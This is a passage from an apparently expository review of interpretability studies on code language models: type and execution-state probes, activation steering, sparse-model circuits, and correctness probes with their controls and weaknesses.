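The details of reading activations also affected the study's results. In an earlier version, the software split CodeLlama's marker into four tokens. Gorgone and Carcassi found the mistake because of a question from reviewers, and correcting it raised the probes' accuracy.

### When the names are wrong

To test for shortcuts, Gorgone and Carcassi renamed every variable and function after a wrong type, so that an integer might be called `var_str`. They then tested the same probes on the renamed programs, where a probe that relied only on names would always be wrong.

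For argument types in unannotated Python, selectivity fell from 84 to 61 for CodeLlama and from 85 to 76 for SantaCoder. The corresponding accuracies, about 74% and 89%, are still far higher than names alone could explain. This is good evidence for the second claim, that a probe can decode the property beyond what shortcuts explain, at least where the shortcut is a variable's name. The probe could still be relying on constants in the code, but this is less of a fault because a type checker uses them too.

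Even in Java, where every variable has a declared type, the misleading names lowered the argument-type scores from 87 to 74 and 71. The names in the training data were random, so the probes can't have learned to rely on them. Names such as `var_str` probably shift the model's activations toward those for strings, and the probe picks up the shift. The odd names may instead disturb the activations in some more general way. Gorgone and Carcassi's tests don't distinguish between these explanations, but a test using equally odd names with no meaning would.

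Gorgone and Carcassi state that linear probes cannot prove that the representations play a causal role when a model generates code. Their study therefore doesn't support the third or fourth claim, both of which concern how a direction affects the output. This matters because a model can represent types and still write code that breaks typing rules. Gorgone and Carcassi cite a finding that almost 94% of the compilation errors in TypeScript code written by models come from failed type checks.

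### Repairing wrong predictions

In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (first posted in 2024, published in 2025), Lucchetti and Guha intervened on the activations of code models as they filled in a missing type annotation. For example, a function `is_palindrome(s)` converts `s` to lower case and compares it with its reverse, so the annotation for `s` should be `str`.

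The researchers started with real Python and TypeScript programs that pass a type checker, and kept the annotations that a model predicted correctly. Then they made random edits until the model got the annotation wrong. An edit could rename a variable or a type, introduce a new name for a built-in type, or delete another annotation, none of which changes what the program does. In one program, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` led a model to predict `Repository`, a type it had made up, although the correct answer was still `dict`.

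For each original program and its edited version, Lucchetti and Guha saved the activation at the last token before the model writes the annotation. The steering vector for a layer is the average difference:

v = average of (h for the original program − h for the edited program).

They added v to the activations on new edited programs that the model got wrong without steering. The 2025 version covers five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. When the programs contained all kinds of edits, steering five adjacent middle layers repaired 50% to 60% of the TypeScript errors, depending on the model. When the only edits were renamed types, it repaired up to 80%. Steering almost always worked better than putting two examples of the task in the prompt.

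The 2024 version gives exact numbers for StarCoderBase-1B, including a comparison with random vectors. The table shows the percentage of errors in Python programs that each vector repaired.

| Edits to the programs | Vector from Python | Vector from TypeScript | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types renamed | 90 | 85 | 10 |
| Other annotations deleted | 48 | 38 | 20 |
| Variables renamed | 24 | 24 | 17 |
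| All kinds | 36 | 27 | 16 |

Random vectors, used as a control, repair between 10% and 20% of wrong answers, because some of these answers are so finely balanced that almost any disturbance changes them. For renamed types, the computed vector repairs nine times as many errors as a random one, so its direction matters.

For renamed variables, the advantage is only 7 points, though with 773 test programs that gap is probably not due to chance. In TypeScript it was 3 points (29% against 26%), which could easily be chance. The larger model in that version, StarCoderBase-7B, had somewhat clearer gaps of 9 points in Python and 17 in TypeScript. Renaming variables most directly tests whether a model infers a variable's type from how the program uses it or guesses it from the name, so the evidence for a robust mechanism is weakest on the edit where it would be most useful.

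The type checker already accepted some of the answers that steering failed to correct. Lucchetti and Guha define success as an annotation that the type checker accepts, but their score counts only the programmer's original annotation as correct. A model that writes `dict` where the programmer wrote the more specific `Config` may satisfy the checker and still get no credit. Across 70 combinations of model, language and edit, steering worked less well where more of the answers scored as wrong already passed the checker (r = −0.69). Lucchetti and Guha conclude that steering switches on type prediction but doesn't make the predicted types more precise.

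There was little choice about the label because a type checker can decide whether a proposed annotation is acceptable, but in languages like Python and TypeScript it can't always find the best one. It will usually also accept `any`, which allows every value and so gives no information about the variable.

### Whether the model normally uses that direction

Lucchetti and Guha argue that the model has learned to predict types from what a program does, and that the errors occur because it fails to apply this ability to unusual-looking code. Their experiment supports this explanation over the alternative that the model never learned to do so, because they add the same vector to every test program although the correct types differ. In the 2025 version, no type is the answer for more than 4 of a model's 100 test programs, so a vector that only pushed the model towards `str` could repair at most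 4% of the errors. The information about which type is correct must come from the model's own processing of the edited program.

The experiment thus supports the third claim, that changing the direction changes the output. However, the direction is closer to an instruction to predict the type properly, and doesn't stand for a particular type. A successful repair also doesn't show that the model relies on this direction when it predicts types in ordinary code.

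One reason for doubt is that the original and edited programs differ in how familiar they look, as well as in whether the model succeeds. The originals come from public code that most of the models saw in training, whereas the edited versions contain names such as `__tmp0`. The average difference between them may largely represent this familiarity. Adding it could then work by cancelling the effect of the strange names, without engaging any mechanism specific to types.

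The score also can't show whether steering does harm. The model gets every test program wrong without steering, so the score starts at zero and steering can only raise it. A vector that repaired half of the errors but spoiled half of the correct predictions would score the same as one that repaired the same errors and spoiled nothing.

In the 2024 version, Lucchetti and Guha fine-tuned StarCoderBase-1B on programs with renamed types and found that it became about as accurate as the steered model. They take this as a sign that steering targets the part of the model responsible for the task. Similar accuracy doesn't show this, because two interventions can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

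Two experiments could provide better evidence. The first would remove the component along v while the model processes unedited programs. If the model then mispredicted many types but could still do other coding tasks, that would support the fourth claim, that the model ordinarily uses the direction. The second would compute another vector from edits that did not mislead the model. If this vector repaired errors equally well, v would mostly represent how edited code looks rather than the difference between success and failure.

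### Shared mechanisms across languages

Python, TypeScript and Java write types differently, so a direction that works in several of them is less likely to depend on the syntax of one. The steering results partly support shared directions. For renamed types in Python programs, a vector from TypeScript repaired 85% of errors and one from Python repaired 90%. Lucchetti and Guha describe transfer as nearly as effective as steering within one language, but this overstates transfer for programs with all kinds of edits. In those programs, the TypeScript vector repaired 27% of Python errors, against 36% for the Python vector. For TypeScript errors, the Python vector repaired 34% and the TypeScript vector 51%. After we subtract the repair rate of random vectors, a little over half of the effect transfers between languages.

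TypeProbe's results on transfer are also uneven. Argument-type probes trained on unannotated Python had a selectivity of 73 on Java for SantaCoder and 47 for CodeLlama. For the type of a call's result, CodeLlama's probe trained on Java scored 91 on Java but only 4 on unannotated Python, as one would expect if the model has not inferred that type there.

A probe can also transfer between languages because of text they share. The number `30328` and most strings look the same in Java and Python, so a probe that detects digits or quotation marks would transfer well. Lists are a better test, because a list is `["a", "b"]` in Python but `Arrays.asList("a", "b")` in the Java programs. SantaCoder's probes still distinguished most of the list types after transfer, which a detector for one language's list syntax could not do.

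In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo looked for the components that carry type information in Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B. They searched the attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between tokens, for ones that attend most strongly from a variable's name to the word that gives its type. They kept only heads that did so for every example in generated sets of Python, Java and Go programs, and found such heads in all three models.

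The researchers then trained probes on the residual stream at the variable's name. Probes trained on one language were 72% to 100% accurate on the others. These probes had a hidden layer, so they could compute more than a linear probe can. The shared-text problem is also more serious here than in TypeProbe, because the type is written in the program. If a head copies the word `int` to the variable's position in all three languages, a probe for `int` will transfer even if the model represents nothing more abstract than that word.

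Finally, North and colleagues zeroed the output of the heads they had found and reran the same probes. The table shows percent accuracy before and after, for probes tested on the language they were trained on.

| Model | Python | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 → 55 | 100 → 85 | 100 → 40 |
| GPT-J 6B | 100 → 30 | 100 → 95 | 100 → 85 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 100 → 44 | 100 → 98 | 100 → 91 |

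North and colleagues conclude that disabling the heads removed type information from the variable names. That is too strong for Java, where Pythia's probe was still 98% accurate. They suggest that the Java and Go probes can still rely on features specific to each language, and speculate that the models may translate other languages into something like Python internally. A simpler explanation for some of the lost accuracy is that the probes had never been trained on activations from a model with heads disabled. Retraining them on such activations would show how much type information was gone.

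The experiment measures the intervention's effect on the probes, so it supports the first claim and adds evidence about how type information reaches a variable's name. It does not show whether the models need these heads to write correct code. The researchers could test that with the same intervention by scoring the models' predictions instead of the probes.

### A complete circuit for one type question

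The best evidence that a model ordinarily uses type information comes from a model designed to be easy to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each component therefore had few connections, which a researcher could follow individually.

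One of their 20 tasks is about types. It uses two programs that differ only in whether they create the variable `current` as an empty set, with `set()`, or as a string. When `current` appears again later, the model has to predict whether the next token is `.add`, which adds an item to a set, or `+=`, which can extend a string.

The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for this task uses two attention heads and has two steps:

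1. At the token `set()`, the first head copies in the name `current`, so that this position now records which variable received the set.
2. When `current` appears again at the end, the second head looks for a position that carries the same name. It finds `set()` and copies its value to the end, where the model uses it to choose `.add`.

The model can't find the variable's initial value without the first step, because the token `set()` doesn't contain the variable's name until the first head puts it there.

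To find circuits like this, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest set of components that could still do the task when all the others were frozen at their average activation. They required an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. When they instead disabled only a circuit's components, performance on its task dropped severely. The circuits are therefore sufficient and necessary for the tasks. This evidence, together with the step-by-step account of how the components interact, supports the fourth claim much better than steering does.

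The result applies to a small, unusual model. Gao and colleagues write that weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. On the paper's tasks, ordinary models with the same training loss needed circuits about 16 times as large, which would be much harder to trace by hand.

Researchers can also use a complete circuit to predict where a model will fail. In another task, a model had to close either a simple list or a list inside a list. Gao and colleagues found that it estimated nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all preceding tokens. Longer lists dilute that average, so the researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

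A similar test applies to the circuit for `current`, which traces the variable back to the token that created it. This gives the right answer in every program of this task. If a program instead contained `current = make_set()`, with `make_set` annotated as returning a set, a type checker would still infer that `current` is a set. But there would be no `set()` token after the variable's name for the second head to find, so the model would need another mechanism to get the type right.

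## Execution state and whether the probe does the computing

A program's execution state is the set of values its variables hold at one moment during a run. Researchers can label it from execution traces and train probes to predict it. As with the loops whose step is odd or even, it is hard to tell whether a probe reads a value that the model computed or computes the value itself from a record of the program's text.

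If a model's activations separately encode the 2 from `a = 2` and the 3 from `a = a + 3`, a linear probe can add them and predict 5 even if the model never did the addition.

Minimal pairs and semantics-preserving edits can't detect a probe that computes the value itself. Such a probe will still be right after someone renames a variable, which is the edit that exposed shortcuts in probes for types, and it will be right on both programs of a minimal pair. The shuffled labels that Silva and colleagues used as a control don't help either, because no probe can learn to predict them on new programs. The same is true of the random labels in TypeProbe.

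### Changing the meaning of the commands

Jin and Rinard designed a control for this problem, using the model they had trained on programs for a robot in a grid. The grid has 8 × 8 squares, and the language has five commands. Each of the 500,000 training examples contains five starting grids, five final grids, and a program of 6 to 10 commands that turns each starting grid into its final grid. Given new pairs of grids, the trained model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

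The experiment had four steps:

1. While the model wrote a program, the researchers saved its activations before each command and averaged them over the layers.
2. They executed the program up to and including that command. This gave the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle.
3. They trained probes to predict these three facts from the activations. One probe was linear, and the others had one or two hidden layers. Each probe's score is the geometric mean of its three accuracies.
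4. They gave the commands new meanings, executed the same programs again, and trained new probes to predict the new states from the original activations.

They tried two sets of new meanings:

| Command | Original | "Flip" | "Adversarial" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | Turn right | Turn left | Move forward |
| `turnLeft` | Turn left | Turn right | Turn right |
| `move` | Move forward | Move forward | Turn left |
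| `pickMarker` | Pick up a marker | Pick up a marker | Turn right |
| `putMarker` | Put down a marker | Put down a marker | Turn left |

Suppose the robot starts facing north and the program is `turnRight`, `move`, `turnLeft`. The robot ends one square east of its start under the original rules, one square west under the flip rules, and one square north under the adversarial rules.

If the activations contain only a record of the starting grids and the commands, a probe should learn any of the three sets of rules about equally well. If they contain the robot's actual state, the new probes have to translate that state into a different one, and should do worse. The translation is fairly easy for the flip rules, which mirror the robot's path, but often impossible for the adversarial rules. Four right turns leave the robot as it was under the original rules but move it four squares under the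 adversarial ones, so a probe given only the original final state can't tell four right turns from no commands at all.

The scores at the end of training were:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse on the new rules, and worse on the adversarial rules than on the flip rules. Jin and Rinard therefore reject the hypothesis that the activations contain only a record of the text.

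The control also gave the right result in a case where the probe must have done the computing. About 20% of the way through training, the model wrote the same program of nine `pickMarker` commands whatever grids it received. Probes scored well at this stage because they only had to learn what one program does, and their scores under the original and flip rules were nearly the same.

The researchers also tested whether the model was recalling states from its training data. Every training program had at least six commands, so the training data included no grid produced by a shorter program. The probe with two hidden layers still gave the robot's position correctly 93% of the time after one command and 75% after five.

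### Objections to the test

The adversarial rules may simply be harder to compute. Only two of the five commands turn the robot under the original rules, but four do under the adversarial ones, so a probe that works from the text has many more turns to track. Jin and Rinard note that some sets of programs may be easier under one set of rules than under the other. In a follow-up test with linear probes on programs of two to five commands, the gap was 16 to 25 points for direction, where the adversarial rules add the most work, but at most 5 for position and at most 1 for obstacles.

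The flip rules avoid this problem because they are almost exactly as hard as the original ones. But a probe with hidden layers can easily mirror a state, so it should do nearly as well on the flip rules even if the activations contain the true state. Its 1.7-point gap is therefore compatible with both hypotheses. The best evidence that the model does the computing is the linear probe's 5.9-point gap on the flip rules.

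That gap may also exist because the prompt contains the final grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original rules. A probe for the original rules can use this information directly, while a probe for the flip rules first has to mirror it. Jin and Rinard repeated the experiment with empty grids in place of the final ones, and had the model process the original programs instead of writing its own. The linear probe then scored 54.6 on the original rules, 54.2 on the flip rules and 47.6 on the adversarial rules. The probe with two hidden layers scored 63.8, 63.7 and 51.3.

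The gap nearly vanishes for the rules that are equally hard, and remains for the rules that may be harder. Jin and Rinard consider the remaining gap strong support for their conclusion, but the evidence seems weaker because they did not measure how hard each set of rules is to learn from the text alone. Training the same probes on the starting grid and the list of commands would measure that difficulty. On the other hand, the model had never processed empty final grids before, and it may track the robot's state only when it has a final grid to aim for.

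### Guessing among the values in the prompt

In ordinary code, too, the text often contains the answer:

```python
a = 3
b = 7
c = 5
a = b
```

The final value of `a` is 7. If all values lie between 0 and 9, a random guess is right 10% of the time. But a probe that detects only which digits appear in the program can guess among 3, 7 and 5 and be right a third of the time, without any information about which variable holds which value.

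Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, applied both baselines to real Python functions. They ran each function, recorded the final value of a variable, and trained probes to predict that value from the activations of four code models. For three of the models, the probes scored 2.8 to 3.7 times the loose baseline of 0.10, which passed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The stricter baseline, the chance of guessing right among the values already in the prompt, was about 0.31. The probes scored only 0.9 to 1.2 times this baseline, and the 95% confidence interval included it for all four models.

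A study that reports only its probes' error can't rule out such guessing. *CodeRL+* (2025), for example, trains linear probes to predict the final values of variables in model-written code, and interprets a lower error as better alignment with what the code does when it runs. Its training and test examples come from the same programming problems, so the error could also fall because the probe learns regularities in those problems.

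The models answered 70% to 75% of the questions about Python functions correctly, so the probe result there is not evidence that they had computed nothing. Ravulapalli and Chadha were looking for cases where a model holds the right value but gives the wrong answer, and their summary is that the probes did not beat the strict baseline on the models' errors. A probe that accurately read a model's false conclusion would be scored as wrong on every one of those errors. The probes also matched the executed value more often than the most recent value in the text (0.25 against 0.12), so they were not just picking the most recent value.

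### A control that worked on lists and failed on code

The same team had obtained much clearer results on a simpler task in *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026). They gave 16 models lists that paired eight nouns with eight action words, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. The loose baseline was 1/25, or 0.04, because there were 25 possible action words, and the strict baseline was 1/8, or 0.125, because each list contained eight of them. On questions that a model got wrong, probes beat the strict baseline by an average of 0.196.

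They then kept the list fixed and asked about each noun in turn. A probe that detects only which words are in the list gives the same prediction every time, so it is right for one noun in eight. The actual probes beat that rate by 0.371 on average, which shows that their predictions depended on the noun in the question.

In another control, the researchers inserted the probe's predicted pair into the prompt just before the question, which raised accuracy by an average of 0.205 across six models. Inserting a wrong pair in the same format lowered accuracy in all 18 runs, by 0.096 on average. The improvement therefore came from the reminder's content rather than its presence.

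This control failed on executed Python. In the model with the clearest results, the probe's prediction repaired 49% of errors, but wrong content repaired 33%. Wrong content also repaired some errors in every other model. Ravulapalli and Chadha conclude that the probe can't separate what the model holds from what the prompt already shows. Part of the effect may be chance, because if a program contains three candidate values and the model has chosen a wrong one, any change that makes it switch to another candidate will fix the error about half the time.

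Code differs from a list because programs keep changing their variables. When Ravulapalli and colleagues added instructions that overwrote earlier pairs, the probes' accuracy on errors fell to near the strict baseline. Two further tests in Ravulapalli and Chadha show the same preference for what stands in the text:

- In a task about tracking the contents of boxes, probes recovered the contents first written in the text with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87. For the contents after later changes, accuracy was 0.00 to 0.29.
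- In a task about predicting a function's output, probes recovered the input at 12.7 to 16.0 times chance and the output at 2.7 to 5.1 times. The models made only 7 to 12 errors here, too few for the planned comparison on errors.

One test on code did succeed. When six models tracked a variable's value through Python programs and got it wrong, probes recovered the correct value at 5.8 to 9.3 times the strict baseline. However, the probes never did better than simply reading the models' own scores for the possible answers.

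A model's answer contains less information than its scores. Suppose a model chooses between answers A and B. It always gives A a score of 0, and it gives B a score of −2 when A is correct and −1 when B is correct. The model always answers A, but anyone who saw both scores could tell which answer was correct. Whenever B is correct, a probe could be right while the model is wrong. This would look like hidden knowledge, even though the same information is in the scores.

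Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore trained a second classifier on the output scores and compared it with a probe on the final activations. They detected no advantage for the activations. On 193 errors that the fully trained Pythia 1.4B made in the list task, the probe was right 14.0% of the time and the classifier 18.1%.

### When the model can use the answer

A researcher can ask whether the model's later layers can use what a probe finds, rather than whether the probe beats a baseline. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested for such use in *From Brewing into Resolution*, with 24,300 short Python programs that have single-digit answers. Each prompt contains a program and ends just before the answer. They saved the activation at the last position after every layer and tested it in two ways.

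The first test was a linear probe for the answer. For the second, they ran the model on a prompt with the question but no program, replaced the last position's activation with the saved activation from the same layer, and ran the remaining layers. If this run favours the right digit, the later layers can use the saved activation without further access to the program.

They call an answer "available" at the first layer where the probe is right, and "ready" at the first layer where both tests are right. The interval between the two is "brewing". In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, brewing lasted an average of 10.7 of the 28 layers. Across 16 models, it took up 24% to 42% of the layers.

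Some answers never became ready, and some became ready but were later lost. The table shows how often each outcome occurred in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for two of the six kinds of program. It counts only programs where the probe was right at some layer.

| Outcome | What happened | Arithmetic | Function calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The answer became ready, and the model gave it | 26.2% | 27.7% |
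| Overprocessed | The answer became ready, but the model gave another | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Misresolved | It never became ready, and the late layers settled on a wrong digit | 11.5% | 3.8% |
| Unresolved | It never became ready, and the late layers settled on no digit | 26.7% | 39.6% |

Chen and colleagues interpret brewing as a phase in which the model turns an answer it already has into a form it can use. But the probe may be computing the answer before the model does, or succeeding by luck. If a probe guessed one of ten digits independently at each layer, it would be right at least once in the first five layers 41% of the time. To guard against lucky guesses, the researchers required the probe to be right at two or three layers in a row, and brewing still lasted around ten layers. A probe that keeps predicting a common digit could still meet this requirement by luck.

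They also checked that the probes had finished training and that the results were statistically stable, but neither check would reveal a probe that computes the answer from the text. One of their findings suggests that some probes may do this. When the arithmetic programs grew from two steps to four, the share of resolved answers fell from 42.6% to 12.6%, yet the layer at which the probe first succeeded hardly changed. A probe that reads the result of a step-by-step computation should succeed at a later layer when there are more steps, unless the model does the steps in parallel.

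The second test has the opposite weakness, because it can miss answers the model can use. A model in the middle of a computation may need to use the program again, and this test removes the program. In the simplest task, where the program only passes a value along, the model's ordinary output was correct for 41.1% of the programs whose answers never became ready.

The researchers also put activations back into the original run. For unresolved answers, they took the activation from the layer where the probe first succeeded and mixed it into one of the last few layers, with a weight of 30%. The model then gave the correct answer in 22% to 38% of cases, depending on the task and the layer. This suggests that some early activations contain more than the program's text, since few layers remained to do the computation. In the control, the same treatment left most answers unchanged when the model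 was already right. A better control would mix in an early activation from a program with a different answer, to measure how many errors any such disturbance repairs.

A comparison of loops with the same steps written out one by one includes this kind of control. Both versions perform the same updates and return the same value, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did better on the loops. In 70 pairs where the model got the written-out version wrong, whether or not it got the loop right, Chen and colleagues copied the output of two late MLP layers from the loop's run into the written-out version's run. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the correct answer's score and corrected 13 of the 70 answers. Copying one MLP layer's output from an unrelated program closed 29.5% of the gap and corrected none. So late MLP layers contribute to the answer in these programs, which probe accuracy alone could not have shown.

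### Programs with redefined operators

The model in the robot experiment had no access to the new rules, which the researchers used only to compute labels. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead puts new rules in the prompt and tests whether models follow them. The programs are written in a small version of C, and each prompt includes a formal definition of every operator.

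In one variant, familiar operators swap meanings. For example, `+` subtracts and `-` adds, so `x = 7 + 2` sets `x` to 5. In another, each operator keeps its meaning but is written as an unfamiliar symbol from an ancient script. The models had to predict the final value of every variable. The table gives percent accuracy for four of the 11 models, with the rules in one of the two formats that the researchers used.

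| Programs and model | Standard | Meanings swapped | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| Written by people: QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| Written by people: GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Written by people: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Randomly generated: GPT-5-mini | 55 | 17 | 23 |
| Randomly generated: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 39 | 47 |

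The title's claim is too broad, because Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the swapped rules almost perfectly on ordinary programs. It did much worse on randomly generated programs, which are far longer, with a median of 794 lines. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better. The format of the rules also matters, since QwQ's accuracy on swapped meanings was 71% with the other format instead of 7%.

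A model that handles programs as more than text could still fail on swapped meanings. For example, a model that automatically computes 9 when it processes `7 + 2` would fail because it would have to discard that result. The smaller losses with new symbols fit this explanation, since those symbols have no familiar meaning that could interfere. Thimmaiah and colleagues did not examine activations, so their results don't show whether the models compute the usual value first.

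Their programs would help test whether the probe does the computing. The line `x = 7 + 2` gives 9 under the usual rules and 5 under the swapped ones, so the model's answer shows which rule it followed. If a probe finds 9 in the middle layers and 5 in the late ones, the model may first apply the usual meaning and then correct it. That change between layers would be hard to explain if the probe worked only from the text of that line.

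Some models write out the execution state, so no probe is needed to read it. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, studied a model trained to write each command of a run followed by the values of all variables. On programs that repeatedly rearrange the values of five variables, its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. Most errors began when the model copied the wrong next command. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at every step, the final state was right 90% of the time after 128 steps. This is direct evidence that the model can compute each new state, but only when the previous state is written in its context. It doesn't show whether a model that answers immediately tracks the state in its activations.

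### Controls for a probe of execution state

A suitable target is one that the chosen probe cannot compute from the text. Consider this program, with random numbers in the first two lines:

```python
a = 6
b = 3
a = a + b
b = a % 2
```

The last line sets `b` to the remainder after dividing `a` by 2, which is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The sum is odd exactly when one of the two starting numbers is odd and the other even. If the activations encode these numbers separately, a linear probe's score has the form f(a) + g(b), with f and g depending on one starting number each. A correct probe needs high scores for odd–even and even–odd, and low scores for odd–odd and even–even. But the first two scores add up to

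f(odd) + g(even) + f(even) + g(odd),

and so do the last two. The first pair therefore can't both be higher than the second pair, and no linear probe can compute the answer from the separate numbers. If one succeeds on new combinations of numbers, some layer must already have combined them.

A network's layers can combine numbers by accident, however, so this target still needs several controls:

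- **An equally hard rule that the program doesn't use.** A second probe could predict whether exactly one of the starting numbers is 5 or more. The model has no reason to compute this. If the second probe does as well as the first, accidental mixing is enough to explain both. This keeps the idea of Jin and Rinard's test but removes the difference in difficulty.
- **A question about another variable.** The final value of `a` is 9. When the question changes from `b` to `a` and the program stays the same, a probe for the requested value should change its prediction.
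- **The strict baseline.** In this program neither final value appears in the text. Where one does, the probe has to beat a guess among the values present, as well as simple rules such as picking the most recent value.
- **A classifier on the model's output scores.** If it does as well as the probe, the probe has found nothing that the output lacks.
- **A swap from another run.** Copying the probed part of the activation from a run where `b` ends as 0 should change the model's answer from 1 to 0. Copying it from another run where `b` ends as 1 should leave the answer alone. The researcher should include programs that the model gets right, because a wrong value can only do visible harm there.

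## Probes and causal subspaces for code correctness

A direction can control a model's answer without indicating whether that answer is right. To test for this, researchers ask a model whether a program is correct, find the directions that control its answer, and check whether those directions also distinguish right answers from wrong ones. These experiments use a test suite to judge correctness, so a "correct" program is only one that passed its tests.

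### A direction for correct programs

In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) used linear artificial tomography (LAT). They paired correct programs with failing ones for the same task, subtracted one activation from the other in each pair, and found the direction along which these differences vary most. A program's score is how far its activation lies along that direction. On two Python benchmarks, this score picked out correct programs more often than the models' output probabilities or stated confidence did.

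The correct program in each training pair was the benchmark's reference solution, while a language model wrote the failing one. The direction may therefore partly reflect coding style rather than correctness.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tried 576 combinations of method, prompt, data and model, and found that none was best everywhere. The task was to pick the one correct program out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks call software libraries, the best combination succeeded 71% to 77% of the time with the direction fitted on other BigCodeBench tasks, but only 16% to 28% with it fitted on tasks generated by a language model.

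They also built pairs that differ only by an injected bug, such as `a - b` in place of `a + b`. On BigCodeBench, directions from these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind with high accuracy, but did not transfer to ranking the benchmark's own candidates. We would expect this if the original directions relied partly on style. It could also mean that injected bugs are unlike the mistakes that models make.

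### Is the program correct, or is the verdict?

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b each write ten solutions per problem. Each model was tested only on its own solutions, so the solutions did not differ in authorship. The researchers showed the model each solution and made it answer in a single token whether the solution was correct, taking the more probable of "Yes" and "No" as its verdict.

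The models were mediocre at distinguishing passing programs from failing ones. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of passing programs they accepted and the share of failing programs they rejected, ranged from 57% to 74%.

Campos and colleagues predict the correctness of the program and the correctness of the verdict separately:

| Program | Verdict | Is the program correct? | Is the verdict correct? |
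|---|---|---|---|
| Passes its tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Passes its tests | No | Yes | No |
| Fails its tests | Yes | No | No |
| Fails its tests | No | No | Yes |

One of the two predictions helps a developer with many candidate programs decide which to test, and the other helps someone who already uses the model as a judge decide when its judgement needs a more resource-intensive check.

A probe direction fitted on true labels can track the model's self-judgement instead, so keeping the two apart also helps to interpret the probe. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models answer questions about mathematics and films, then asked each model whether its answer was correct. Using the answers from one subject, Lu subtracted the average activation on wrong answers from the average on correct ones, without using the self-judgements, and tested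 the resulting direction on the other subject.

The test used only answers where the truth and the model's judgement conflicted. A direction for truth should score correct answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed. In all eight tests, the wrong answers usually scored higher, with an AUROC of 0.567 to 0.874 for that order. Lu kept only confident judgements, so the result doesn't show how common such conflicts are. None of the questions were about code.

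### Six ways to predict correctness

Campos and colleagues compared six predictors, none of which executes the program:

| Predictor | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Confidence | The probability of the model's verdict, or of "Yes" when the target is the program |
| EigenScore | How much the activations differ across several solutions to one problem |
| Ordinary probe | A linear classifier on the whole activation just before the verdict |
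| LAT | The direction that varies most between passing and failing solutions |
| Counterfactual simulation | How consistently other runs adopt a candidate's verdict after a swap |
| Value probe | A linear classifier on the six coordinates used for the swap |

EigenScore assigns one score to each problem, so the researchers tested whether it could predict if at least half of a problem's solutions would pass. It had no consistent advantage over the other methods and was often near chance. They used LAT only to predict whether programs were correct.

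The last two methods come from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They reasoned that if a model solves a task by a systematic procedure, the parts of its activations that carry it out should remain informative when irrelevant details change. In one task, a model had to decide whether a price lay between two bounds. When the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, counterfactual simulation predicted the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.631 for confidence and 0.627 for an ordinary probe. It was the best method on eight of ten such changes, all in natural-language tasks.

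### Finding the part that controls the verdict

Both methods require locating the part of the activation that encodes the verdict. Campos and colleagues found it with distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

A small network from that paper shows why a search is necessary. Its inputs p and q are each 1 for true or 0 for false, and it should answer "true" only if both are true. It computes

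H₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and H₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and answers "true" if H₁ + H₂ exceeds 1.8. If p is false and q is true, the activations are (−0.34, 0.94) and the answer is "false". If both are true, they are (0.60, 1.28), which add up to 1.88, and the answer is "true".

Suppose we want to change only p from false to true in the first run. Copying H₁ from the second run gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still "false". The swap fails because the network stores p across both numbers, along the direction (0.94, 0.34). Copying the component along that direction instead gives (0.60, 1.28) and the answer "true".

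DAS finds such directions by gradient descent. In the version used by Campos and colleagues, the activation after a swap is

h_new = h(b) + RRᵀ(h(s) − h(b)).

The base b is the run being modified, and the source s is the run being copied from. The six columns of R are orthogonal unit vectors. Multiplying the difference between the two runs' activations by Rᵀ gives its components along these six directions, and multiplying those six numbers by R turns them back into a change to the full activation. The part of the activation outside this six-dimensional subspace stays as it was in the base run.

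The researchers kept the language model fixed and adjusted R until the swap made the base run give the source's verdict. The swap therefore had to change the base run's answer if and only if the two verdicts differed. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new swaps that produce the intended verdict.

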